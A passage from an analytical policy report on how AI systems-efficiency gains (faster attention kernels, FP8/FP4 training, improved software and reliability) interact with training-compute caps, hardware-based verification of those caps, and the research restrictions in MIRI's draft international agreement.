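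*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest FlashAttention kernel, which is written for the B200 and reduces the delay from the chip's slow exponential circuits. Processing one block of the attention table takes 1,024 clock cycles for the matrix multiplications and another 1,024 for the exponentials. The kernel works on two blocks at once, so the chip can multiply matrices for one while it calculates exponentials for the other. The kernel also approximates some exponentials with ordinary multiplications and additions, which use otherwise idle circuits.

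FlashAttention-4 does up to 1,613 trillion operations per second in BF16, or 71% of the B200's peak. It is up to 1.3 times as fast as the kernel in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a simpler language for writing kernels. If attention takes a fifth of the training time, switching to FlashAttention-4 speeds up the whole run by about 5% from the cuDNN kernel and about 14% from the Triton one.

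Further work on a kernel already at 71% of peak can make it at most 1.4 times as fast, and recent improvements have been smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average improvement of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 across 24 test cases, which would speed up the same run by a little over 1%. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an AI coding agent wrote attention kernels for the H100 and B200 generations that were 1.10 and 1.07 times as fast as the best existing ones. The agent's kernels cover only the forward pass.

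Much larger speed-ups are usually measured against a weak baseline. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta whose kernels for advertising models ran 1.2 to 17 times as fast as equivalent code in PyTorch, a general-purpose programming library. Developers of large language models have already replaced most such code. *FastKernels* (2026) tests AI-written kernels against code that companies use in production. One agent's kernels were 1.29 times as fast on average for the simplest operations, but only 1.03 times as fast for the one larger component it got right.

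### Lower precision

Lower-precision number formats raise a chip's peak performance much more than they speed up a whole training run. On recent NVIDIA chips, FP8 doubles the peak performance of 16-bit formats. FP4 reaches four times the 16-bit peak on the GB200 and six times on the GB300, according to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

*InfraRSI* (2026) reports that switching to FP8 made training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 30% faster on the H200 and 58% faster on the H20, which has similar memory speed but only 15% of the H200's peak performance. The H20 spends most of its time calculating, so faster arithmetic helps it more. When two chips shared each matrix multiplication, the gain was still 54% on the H20 but fell to 3% on the H200, where communication had become the bottleneck.

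FP8 also requires extra work to limit rounding errors. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training method DeepSeek developed for V3 that uses FP8 for storage and communication as well as arithmetic. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) explains two of the method's precautions. Each group of 128 numbers has its own scaling factor, and the chips regularly move running totals into FP32 because their FP8 circuits add up results with only 14 bits. According to the paper, the need for such measures suggests that earlier FP8 methods had not been economical.

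FP4 training is newer. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format, and compared it with a model trained in FP8. The FP4 model's prediction error was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and a little over 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%, though the FP4 model was slightly worse at coding. The experiment did not measure speed. It also doesn't show how many more operations the FP4 model would have needed to match the FP8 model, so the loss in algorithmic efficiency can't be subtracted from the gain in speed.

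NVIDIA kept 16% of the model's main layers in BF16 because training diverged when every layer used FP4. This limits the speedup. If those layers take 16% of the time in a BF16 run and a GB200 runs the rest four times as fast, the new run takes 0.16 + 0.84/4 = 0.37 of the original time, making it 2.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 3.3 times for a GB300. Attention also stays in higher precision, which reduces both figures further.

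The method may work for much larger models. NVIDIA says in *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* that it has used NVFP4 to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. There is less independent evidence at that size, and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) limits its conclusions to medium-sized models.

### The same chips with newer software

MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, measures how long it takes to train a given model to a given accuracy. If a number format speeds up computation but makes the model learn more slowly, the measured time reflects both effects. Companies often enter the same chips more than once, so comparing their results over time shows how much software has improved.

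The table gives results for Llama 3.1 405B on 512 chips. Versions 5.0 and 5.1 are successive 2025 rounds of the benchmark. NVIDIA reported the relative speeds. The chip-hours are calculated from those speeds and the H100's training time of 269 minutes, which NVIDIA reported for version 5.0.

| Chip and round | Precision | Speed relative to H100 | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, version 5.0 | FP8 | 1.0 | 2,300 |
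| GB200, version 5.0 | FP8 | 2.2 | 1,040 |
| GB200, version 5.1 | Mostly FP4 | 3.2 | 720 |
| GB300, version 5.1 | Mostly FP4 | 4.2 | 550 |

Between the two rounds, the GB200 became about 1.4 times as fast. NVIDIA found a similar improvement of 42% per chip on clusters of about 2,500 chips. Under a chip-hour cap, this allows nearly as much growth as raising utilization to 60% does in the example. NVIDIA introduced FP4 and other software improvements in the same round, so the results don't separate their effects.

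Results from the next round, version 6.0, are harder to interpret because the cluster was larger, and larger clusters are less efficient. On the same model, 8,192 GB200s finished in 7.07 minutes, or about 970 chip-hours, compared with roughly 850 for 5,120 Blackwell chips in version 5.1. The software may have improved even though chip-hours rose.

A second set of measurements keeps the hardware fixed and breaks down the gain. Over three months in 2026, NVIDIA raised the training speed of DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip, an increase of 27%. NVIDIA attributes these gains on its MLPerf version of the model to four groups of changes:

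- Letting the chips run a full training step without waiting for the server's main processor, and merging kernels, made training at least 8% faster.
- Faster routing of tokens to experts added 5%. One routing kernel became five times as fast.
- Better overlap of communication with computation added 8%.
- Dividing the model's layers more evenly among the chips added 4%.

Together these come to about 27%, which matches the overall increase, though the two sets of tests may not include exactly the same changes. The first group nearly doubled the speed of GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model. Each kernel finishes sooner in a small model, so more time is probably lost waiting for the main processor.

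The GB300's peak is about 5,000 trillion operations per second in FP8. If that is the right peak for the DeepSeek-V3 tests, utilization rose from 26% to 33%. A further year of improvement at the same pace would bring it to 86%, far above any figure in developers' reports, so the pace is likely to slow as the software for this chip matures.

These results probably overstate what a developer would gain. NVIDIA sells the chips and tunes its software for each benchmark, and the speed per chip is its own calculation rather than an official MLPerf result. The benchmark runs also last only minutes or a few hours, so they hardly reflect the failures that interrupt a training run that lasts several months.

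### Time lost to failures

Reliability engineering once offered large gains. The 2024 survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* mentions a run that should have taken about 25 days at its measured utilization but took about 57. Without any delays, the run would have done more than twice as much training per reserved chip-hour.

Training runs now lose less time to interruptions, so there is less to gain from preventing them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, in 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 H100s. Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, so perfect reliability would have increased useful training time by at most 11%. ByteDance later reached 97% over three months on 9,600 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which leaves a possible gain of 3%.

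The example run needs only 1,000 chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 chips. At that rate, the run would have about 270 failures in 90 days. If each failure wasted half an hour, the developer would lose 6% of the run.

Failures can also slow a run without stopping it. *TrainMover* cites measurements in which network problems and competing tasks slowed training by 35% on average. Beam's chips ran more slowly for a while after each restart, which is why their utilization averaged 18% instead of 21%. Eliminating that slow period would have made training up to 17% faster, a larger gain than most of the kernel improvements described above.

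### The ceiling on software gains

From 40% utilization, software can gain at most a factor of 2.5 at a given precision. Lower precision multiplies this bound by the increase in peak performance that the chip supports. For a run that starts in a 16-bit format, the ceilings are:

| Chip | Shortest format | Increase in peak performance | Ceiling from 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16-bit | none | 2.5-fold |
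| H100 | FP8 | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| GB200 | FP4 | 4-fold | 10-fold |
| GB300 | FP4 | 6-fold | 15-fold |

The 90-day run on 1,000 H100s could therefore never exceed 1.5 × 10^25 operations. A developer starting at Beam's 21% could grow by a larger factor, 4.8-fold at the same precision, but would have the same maximum as everyone else with those chips.

Some papers appear to exceed the bound because they divide low-precision training speed by peak 16-bit speed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does this and notes that its utilization figure can exceed 100%. On a GB300, utilization calculated this way could in theory reach 600%.

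Real runs stay well below the ceiling. The highest utilization in the reports above is 59%, and even a highly optimized attention kernel reaches only 71% of peak. Raising utilization from 40% to 55%, roughly as ByteDance did, makes the run 1.4 times as large. Including the 30% gain from FP8 on the H200 brings this to 1.8 times, and the GB200's further 1.4-fold gain from FP4 and newer software would bring it to 2.5 times. This last figure is only a rough guide, because it combines results for different chips and models and may count some software improvements twice.

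### Gains that compound

Algorithmic efficiency has no comparable ceiling calculable from a chip's specifications. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated its growth from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and publication year. The effect of the year shows how much less computation a newer model needs for the same result.

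"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), or fell by a factor of 2.8 per year (1.8 to 5.3). The estimate should include few gains from systems engineering because it measures computation by parameters and training tokens. A faster kernel affects it only if developers use the time saved to find better algorithms.

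Chips have improved more slowly. NVIDIA calculates that the GB200 delivers 1.9 times as much training per dollar as the H100 at published rental prices, but this compares the GB200 running mostly in FP4 with the H100 in FP8. With both in FP8 and using version 5.0 software, the ratio falls to 1.3. Most of the reported gain per dollar therefore comes from lower precision and newer software. The B200 delivers about 1.6 times the H100's peak 16-bit performance per watt, based on the chips' power ratings.

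NVIDIA announced the two generations two years apart. The next table shows how long each kind of progress would take to match the 2.5-fold ceiling on utilization gains. It also includes Moore's law, which Ho and colleagues use as a benchmark for hardware.

| Kind of progress | Rate | Time to reach 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2-fold every 8 months | 11 months |
| Moore's law | 2-fold every 2 years | 2.6 years |
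| Peak 16-bit performance per watt | 1.6-fold in 2 years | 4 years |
| Training per dollar in FP8 | 1.3-fold in 2 years | 7 years |

The last two rows each extrapolate from a single change of hardware generation, so they are weak evidence of a long-term trend. The per-dollar figure also uses prices from one date, so it misses any fall in H100 rental prices. Better data could change the order of the hardware rows, but hardware would have to improve several times as fast to match the central estimate for algorithms.

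That estimate is uncertain too, and the historical average hides large jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. A cap adopted between two such changes might weaken slowly for several years and then suddenly lose its effect.

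The same study found that the gains depend on scale. For training runs of only 10^16 operations, algorithmic progress over ten years might give a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 from Moore's law. At the largest scales, the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a factor of about 22,000. If progress continues to depend on scale, a cap that keeps runs from growing would also slow algorithmic progress, and the historical rate would overstate how much efficiency erodes the cap.

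Changes in how developers train models point in the other direction. Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining, the main run on a large body of text. Epoch AI notes that reasoning training, a later stage in which a model practises solving problems, can add much more capability per operation than pretraining. It compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which is probably the same model after reasoning training. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions and o1-high scored 77%, though the additional training likely took less than 10% of the original computation. Part of the improvement came from letting the model think longer before answering, so the comparison doesn't give a growth rate for training alone.

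Algorithmic progress would reach the GB300's 15-fold ceiling in less than five years even at the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range, a halving every 14 months. At their central estimate, it would take about two years and seven months.

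## Checking an operation cap by counting hardware

An operation cap withstands gains in systems efficiency only if someone counts the operations. An inspector at a data centre can count chips, check how long they ran and read the electricity meter, but cannot observe the operations directly. Regulators may therefore measure hardware use and convert it to operations. The conversion requires a figure for utilization, and if that figure is too low, better software still allows a larger run.

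The formula based on a model's design avoids this conversion, but it requires the number of parameters and training tokens, which developers often treat as trade secrets. Partly for this reason, Erben, Heim and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on hardware-based estimates. They also like that the method is simple and works for any kind of training. For AlphaGo Zero, chip time would have covered both the searches and the training steps, without a separate term for each. But nobody can divide chip time between activities that share a chip, so a rule that exempts some kinds of computation still needs the formula.

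Hardware also gives regulators something to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the rules of the European Union, the United States and Britain and finds that all three have relied on figures reported by developers, without setting up an independent technical way to verify them.

### Estimates with and without utilization

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute describes a hardware-based estimate that leaves out utilization. The developer multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak performance. The example run uses 90,000 chip-days, and an H100 at peak does 8.6 × 10^19 FP16 operations per day, so the estimate is 7.7 × 10^24 operations. That is 2.5 times the actual number, because the calculation in effect assumes 100% utilization.

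The Forum considers the formula more precise and often preferable. It suggests the hardware method for initial assessments of which models need a closer look. An overestimate does little harm in those assessments, but it would make a cap much stricter. After 36 days, a developer at 40% utilization would reach a limit of 3.1 × 10^24 operations by the hardware count, having performed only 1.2 × 10^24.

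The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models include utilization. Providers multiply the number of chips, the peak performance of each chip, the training time and the average utilization "achieved or expected". If the number of chips changes during training, they calculate each period separately and add the results. Providers may use either this method or the formula, but they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

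Two worked examples in the guidelines assume 50% utilization in the absence of a measurement. The first is an image model trained for 200,000 hours on A100s, according to its published description. At the Commission's assumed peak of 300 trillion operations per second, that gives about 10^23 operations. The second is a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 hours on H100s, which gives 6.5 × 10^23. If this developer's actual utilization was 30%, the correct figure would be 4.0 × 10^23, and at 60% it would be 7.9 × 10^23.

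The assumed 50% utilization is higher than all but one of the figures in the developers' reports listed in the previous section, so it probably overstates utilization in most runs. An overestimate has little effect here, because the Commission used the examples only to help choose a threshold for which models count as general-purpose. But under a cap, the assumed figure would determine how much hardware a developer may use.

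### Measured and assumed utilization

If the inspector measures utilization, the hardware-based estimate rises and falls with the number of operations. Suppose the developer in the example runs 1,000 H100s for 90 days at 60% utilization. An inspector who enters 60% gets 4.6 × 10^24 operations, which exceeds the cap of 3.1 × 10^24. An inspector who assumes 40% gets 3.1 × 10^24 and approves the run. The estimate then misses a third of the operations. When actual utilization is higher than the assumption,

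**share of operations missed = 1 − assumed utilization / actual utilization**

A mistake about precision has a larger effect. If the run uses FP8 at 60% utilization and the inspector assumes FP16 at 40%, the chips perform 9.2 × 10^24 operations and the inspector misses two thirds of them. For chips that handle several formats at once, Erben, Heim and colleagues advise using the peak performance of the shortest format, though this may overstate the total.

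The table shows how the assumption affects a cap of 3.1 × 10^24 operations that an inspector checks only by counting chip-hours on H100s in FP16.

| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours the inspector allows | Actual run at 40% utilization | Actual run at 60% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.32 million | 6.2 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 2.16 million | 3.1 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 1.73 million | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
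| 60% | 1.44 million | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 100% | 0.86 million | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |

In every row, raising actual utilization from 40% to 60% increases the number of operations in the run by half. A fixed utilization assumption therefore turns the operation cap into a chip-hour cap, whatever value the regulator picks. If the regulator assumes 60%, no developer in the published reports would exceed the cap, but a developer at 40% could use only two thirds of it. If the regulator assumes 20%, which fits some recent runs, a developer at 60% could perform three times the permitted operations.

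A developer's own utilization figure doesn't give the inspector an independent check, because the developer calculates it from the model's design and the number of tokens processed per second. When the example cluster trains the 70-billion-parameter model on about 940,000 tokens per second, each token takes 4.2 × 10^11 operations. Multiplying these two numbers and dividing by the cluster's peak performance gives a utilization of 40%. An inspector who multiplies that 40% by the peak performance and the duration gets back the developer's formula count, including any error in the reported number of parameters or tokens.

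Comparing the two methods is informative only if the inspector gets utilization from another source. Erben, Heim and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. If the inspector knows only this range, 2.16 million H100-hours in FP16 could mean anything from 1.5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^24 operations. The study reports that hardware and formula estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and suggests treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. This test might catch a developer that leaves most of a run out of its report, but it would not detect a rise in utilization from 40% to 60%.

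The study also describes how a cloud company could estimate a customer's total computation by multiplying peak performance, available time and "assumed average utilisation". It calls this estimate an upper bound on the size of a training run, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work. The bound holds only if the assumed utilization is at least as high as the actual utilization. A customer who trains the whole time at 60% utilization would exceed a bound calculated at 40%.

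Estimates made before training have a similar weakness. Suppose a developer expects 40% utilization and gets permission to train for 90 days, but its engineers raise utilization to 60% halfway through. The run reaches the cap on day 75. If it continues until day 90, it uses 3.9 × 10^24 operations, a quarter more than allowed. The Commission's rule of adding up separate periods would account for the change if the developer also updated its utilization figure for each period. If the developer kept assuming 40%, the Commission's 30% error margin would cover the difference only up to an actual utilization of 52%.

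### The limit of 16 H100s

MIRI's proposed agreement relies entirely on a hardware limit for small clusters. Clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. Smaller clusters could stay outside, and nobody would routinely check what they compute. The ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would still apply to them, but in practice the main obstacle to breaking it would be the speed of their chips.

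The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 operations, an unprecedentedly long run that might attract attention. This matches the full FP16 peak performance of the chips:

10^24 / (16 × 990 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 731 days

No developer trains at full peak. But the notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assume FP8 at 50% utilization, which is as fast as FP16 at full peak because FP8 doubles the peak. The paper calls these parameters realistic but optimistic. At 40% of FP16 peak, the run would take five years.

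The table compares these cases with newer chips. The limit counts H100-equivalents, so it permits seven B200s. In April 2026 MIRI added a limit on the combined memory of unmonitored clusters, described in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

| Chips and precision | Utilization | Days to reach 10^24 operations | Operations in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, FP16 | 40% | 1,827 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
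| 16 H100s, FP8 | 40% | 913 | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| 16 H100s, FP8 | 50% | 731 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| 16 H100s, FP8 | 60% | 609 | 6.0 × 10^23 |
| 7 B200s, FP4 | 40% | 459 | 7.9 × 10^23 |
| 7 B200s, FP4 | 60% | 306 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

MIRI's figure is conservative for H100s, because it overstates the speed of an FP16 run at 40% utilization by a factor of 2.5. With the 30% gain from FP8 that *InfraRSI* measured on the H200, the same cluster would still need a little under four years, about twice as long as MIRI says.

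The margin is thinner for B200s. Seven of them are no faster than 16 H100s in FP16, but with the FP4 speed-up of about 2.7 times calculated in the previous section, a cluster that starts from 40% utilization in FP16 would finish in about 680 days. A figure that is generous for H100s is therefore slightly too long for B200s, if the FP4 method works as well at this scale as it did in NVIDIA's tests.

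Two years may also be too long a training time to assume. Erben, Heim and colleagues report that leading developers usually train for two to four months, and that experts consider runs of more than a year unlikely. In one year, the cluster in MIRI's calculation would perform half the operations needed to reach the ban's threshold. Seven B200s running in FP4 at 60% utilization would exceed that threshold within a year, though no published run comes close to 60% of FP4 peak.

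Faster software, shorter formats and chips that support those formats would all shorten the 730 days. To keep the time constant, the regulator would have to lower the limit in proportion. If each H100-equivalent became twice as fast in actual training, the limit would have to fall from 16 to 8. MIRI mentions 8 as a possible revision and would let the agreement's technical body make it. But MIRI also expects clusters to become quite difficult to find below about 100 chips, and concedes that even 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Better systems efficiency would therefore require a lower limit that is harder to enforce.

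The same cluster limit does much less to support MIRI's lower threshold of 10^22 operations, above which runs need approval. Even at 40% of FP16 peak, 16 H100s reach that threshold in 18 days. MIRI accepts this because it chose the cluster size to keep the higher, prohibited level out of practical reach.

### Evidence from logs, re-runs and power meters

Inside monitored facilities, inspectors could replace the assumed utilization with evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. Three use equipment: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The methods are meant for thousands of chips running for months, so most would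 not help with a cluster of 16.

For a count of operations, the main kinds of technical evidence differ in what they leave out.

| Evidence | What the inspector learns | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Utilization and precision |
| Operation counters in the chips | Executed operations | How many of them were recomputation |
| Re-running declared training | The model and data, and so the useful operations | Any computation the developer did not declare |
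| Power measurements | Energy use, and roughly how busy the chips were | Precision and purpose of the work |

Cloud companies already log chip-hours and hardware configurations for billing, and Ansari rates this evidence as usable today. But each company's records cover only its own machines and give little information about how much useful arithmetic the chips did. Developers have more detailed utilization logs, but a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, and individual logs become unwieldy. Erben, Heim and colleagues suggest that developers submit averages instead.

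An operation count based on the average number of chips and their average utilization can be wrong unless utilization is weighted by chip-hours. Suppose 1,000 chips run at 60% utilization for the first half of a run and 500 chips run at 40% for the second. Multiplying the average number of chips, 750, by the average utilization over time, 50%, understates the operations by 6%.

A counter in the chip would remove the need to estimate utilization. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but its designers intended them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence if the chip's owner is uncooperative. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually give the smallest margins of error.

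Such counters record executed operations. If the example run used full recomputation, they would show 4.1 × 10^24 operations instead of 3.1 × 10^24. An inspector checking a cap on useful operations would have to know how much work the software repeated and subtract it.

*Re-running.* The developer declares its training code and data and hands over saved copies of the model from different points in the run. An inspector then repeats a few stretches of the training on trusted chips and compares the results with the saved copies. A match is evidence for the size of the model and the amount of data, from which the formula gives the number of operations. Better kernels don't affect this count. Repeating 1% of the example run would occupy 100 H100s for nine days at 40% utilization.

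A re-run confirms the declared work but doesn't show whether the chips did anything else. To check this, Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared work with the total computation that sensors indicate. The inspector then has to judge how long the declared work should have taken, which depends on utilization. Suppose the developer declares the example run as occupying 1,000 chips for 90 days. If 40% is the best utilization anyone could achieve with this model and cluster, the run accounts for all the chip time. If 60% is achievable, the run needed only 60 days, and the other 720,000 chip-hours could reflect either inefficient software or undeclared work.

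Baker and colleagues list estimating this best achievable utilization, and the power use that goes with it, as an open research problem. The best achievable utilization also rises as software improves, so an inspector who relies on last year's estimate would accept too much chip time as necessary. Verification therefore requires people who follow current systems engineering.

*Power.* Data centres already meter their electricity, and Ansari considers power measurements good enough today for detecting large-scale computing. They are a coarse measure of operations, however. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. On the power figures assumed in the section on energy caps, the chips in a cluster of 375 H100s at 40% utilization could draw that much, and so could those in a cluster of 300 H100s at 60%, but the smaller cluster would perform 20% more operations.

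If inspectors know the number of chips, they can use power draw to estimate utilization more precisely. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s that draw 500 kW are running at 60% utilization. A meter error of 5% would put utilization between 55% and 65%, a much narrower range than the general 20% to 60%. But the calculation depends on knowing how much power the chips draw at rest. It also can't distinguish number formats. If FP8 uses the same power as FP16, a 90-day run could contain either 4.6 × 10^24 or 9.2 × 10^24 operations. Scientific simulations can also look similar to training. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

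MIRI's draft would let inspectors combine power measurements, declared workloads and re-runs. It would also let the technical body limit how many operations per second chips may perform, mainly to distinguish the use of existing models from training. Combined with a limit on chip-hours, this restriction would work like the cap on the achieved rate described earlier and keep better software from enlarging the allowed run.

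States may be reluctant to disclose utilization. An article in War on the Rocks, a security policy publication, considers a US-China agreement on declaring large training runs. To check compliance, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, utilization, network traffic and details of the training itself. This information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A fixed utilization figure in the agreement would avoid some of this disclosure, but it would also let better software enlarge the allowed run.

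Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but could after about five years of serious effort. One approach would require special verification hardware in data centres and a separate facility, trusted by all sides, to analyse the results confidentially. States that adopted an operation cap before then would probably have to check it by counting chip-hours and agreeing on a utilization figure.

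## When a cap gives reason to restrict systems research

A government that adopts a training cap may also want to restrict research that weakens it. For a cap on operations, there is a short argument for leaving systems research alone:

1. Governments should restrict research to protect a cap only if the research enlarges the run that the cap allows.
2. Under an operation cap, systems research does not enlarge the allowed run.
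3. An operation cap therefore gives no reason to restrict systems research.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises need qualifying. The second holds only if the cap counts useful operations, weights them equally at every precision, and can be checked without assuming a utilization figure. If the cap counts executed operations or weights them by bits, systems research can allow a larger training run under the same cap. Regulators can fix that by rewriting a sentence of the rule, which is far easier than policing what engineers work on. The inspection problem is harder to fix, because inspectors may not have better evidence than an assumed utilization figure for years.

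The first premise is too narrow because it would exempt algorithmic research, which worries supporters of caps most. Algorithmic research doesn't enlarge the allowed run either, since 3.1 × 10^24 operations remain 3.1 × 10^24 whatever the algorithm. A better test would be whether the research lets developers train more capable models within the cap or makes violations easier to carry out unnoticed. Under a well-written operation cap, systems research does neither directly, though it might do both indirectly.

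### Two wordings of Article VIII

Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement restricts research, and MIRI has published two wordings of it. The broader one, which accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier models if those improvements would raise capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". The definition of these methods lists model architectures, data curation, parallelism strategies (ways of dividing a training run among chips) and "other training methods".

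The November 2025 agreement uses the narrower wording. According to MIRI's *Summary*, that wording covers methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". The agreement keeps the definition that mentions parallelism strategies, but this part of Article VIII no longer uses the defined term.

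The table applies both wordings to some typical pieces of systems research. Neither text mentions kernels, so several of the answers are interpretations.

| Research | Broader wording | Narrower wording |
|---|---|---|
| A kernel that makes a training run 5% faster | Probably restricted | Not restricted, because the saving isn't dramatic |
| A parallelism strategy that raises utilization from 41% to 55% | Restricted | Probably not restricted |
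| An FP4 method that makes training 2.7 times as fast | Restricted | Unclear |
| A kernel useful only for running finished models | Probably not restricted | Not restricted |
| A training method optimized for consumer graphics cards | Restricted by a separate clause | Restricted if it would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities |
| A more efficient AI chip | Restricted | Restricted |

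The broader wording has no minimum size, so it would cover even AlphaEvolve's kernel, which saved 1% of Gemini's training time. It probably leaves out kernels for running finished models, because the definition excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters. But an attention kernel written for finished models can often do the forward pass in training too, so the same code would count as restricted research only when used for training.

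The effect of the narrower wording depends largely on what "computational resources" means. Even the FP4 method doesn't reduce the number of operations, but if the phrase means chip time, the method saves 63%, which a regulator could well call dramatic. Improvements to single kernels save much less, but their savings add up over time, and the article has no rule for small improvements that are dramatic when combined.

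The notes to Article VIII don't make clear whether its research ban covers faster kernels. The drafters want to stop capabilities from advancing while the number of training operations stays constant, and a faster kernel doesn't cause that kind of advance. They also say the ban should cover all research that might make AI "more efficient to train", which a faster kernel does. But they equate this with algorithmic progress, so they probably weren't thinking of kernels.

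*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defends research restrictions by citing three risks from algorithms. The number of operations needed for a given capability is falling steadily, by a factor of three each year. It can also drop suddenly, as it did with the transformer, which cut it 7.2-fold by one estimate. Finally, new kinds of AI could emerge that need little computation. None of these risks involves getting more operations out of a chip. The paper also aims to keep the restrictions as narrow as possible, which favours exempting ordinary kernels.

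One reason in the notes also applies to systems research. The drafters would restrict the design of more efficient chips partly because a data centre that used them would need less electricity and be easier to hide. Better software has the same effect. At 60% utilization, 667 H100s do the work of 1,000 at 40%, and on the power figures assumed earlier they draw about 333 kW instead of 400 kW. If this is a good reason to restrict chip design, it is also a reason to restrict research on kernels, though a weaker one, because chips can improve much further than kernels can.

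The agreement divides restricted research into a banned category and a controlled one, in which researchers may continue but governments monitor the work and make it available for international review. Kernels could also be controlled through a separate rule that allows training runs above 10^22 operations to use only techniques on an approved list. A developer might therefore be free to write a new kernel but still need permission to use it in such a run. Kernels that leave the mathematics of training unchanged would be good candidates for blanket approval, since inspectors could check their results against those of an older kernel.

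### More experiments below the limit

An operation cap limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. Raising utilization from 40% to 60% increases the number of 10^22-operation experiments that the example's 1,000 H100s can complete in 90 days from 308 to 462. Under MIRI's draft, experiments up to this size need no approval, although Article VIII might restrict their subject. Barnett estimates that training all the models for the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, or about 1/250 of one such experiment.

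Extra experiments improve the largest legal model more when research is short of computation than when it is short of ideas and people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily developers can substitute computation and research labour for each other. The two are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but strong complements in an alternative that accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. If they are complements, a shortage of either holds back progress.

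The case for restricting systems research is stronger if the alternative model, in which labour can't easily replace computation, is right. A developer with plenty of researchers and too few chips could then do almost 50% more research if better kernels raised utilization from 40% to 60%. If labour can replace computation, the developer could make much of the same progress without those kernels. The data are too limited to show which model is right, partly because good measures of research computation and wages are hard to find.

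Doubling research effort may also fail to double the rate of progress, because parallel projects can duplicate one another. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this.

A more important uncertainty is whether a single improvement in systems efficiency speeds up algorithmic progress permanently or gives it a single boost. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the operations available for experiments. Raising utilization from 40% to 60% then makes progress 22% faster, and algorithms improve 3.8-fold a year instead of threefold. After two years, a run at the limit has 1.6 times the effective compute it would have had without the better software. This gain exceeds the 1.5-fold direct gain under a chip-hour cap, and it keeps growing.

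*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which the effect happens only once, because progress depends on how fast computation grows rather than how much there is. The size of the effect can be estimated roughly by assuming that computation for experiments has grown about 4.5-fold a year, like computation for training, while algorithms have improved threefold a year. A 50% increase in computation then corresponds to about a 1.35-fold improvement in algorithms. Even raising utilization from 40% to 100% would improve algorithms only about twofold.

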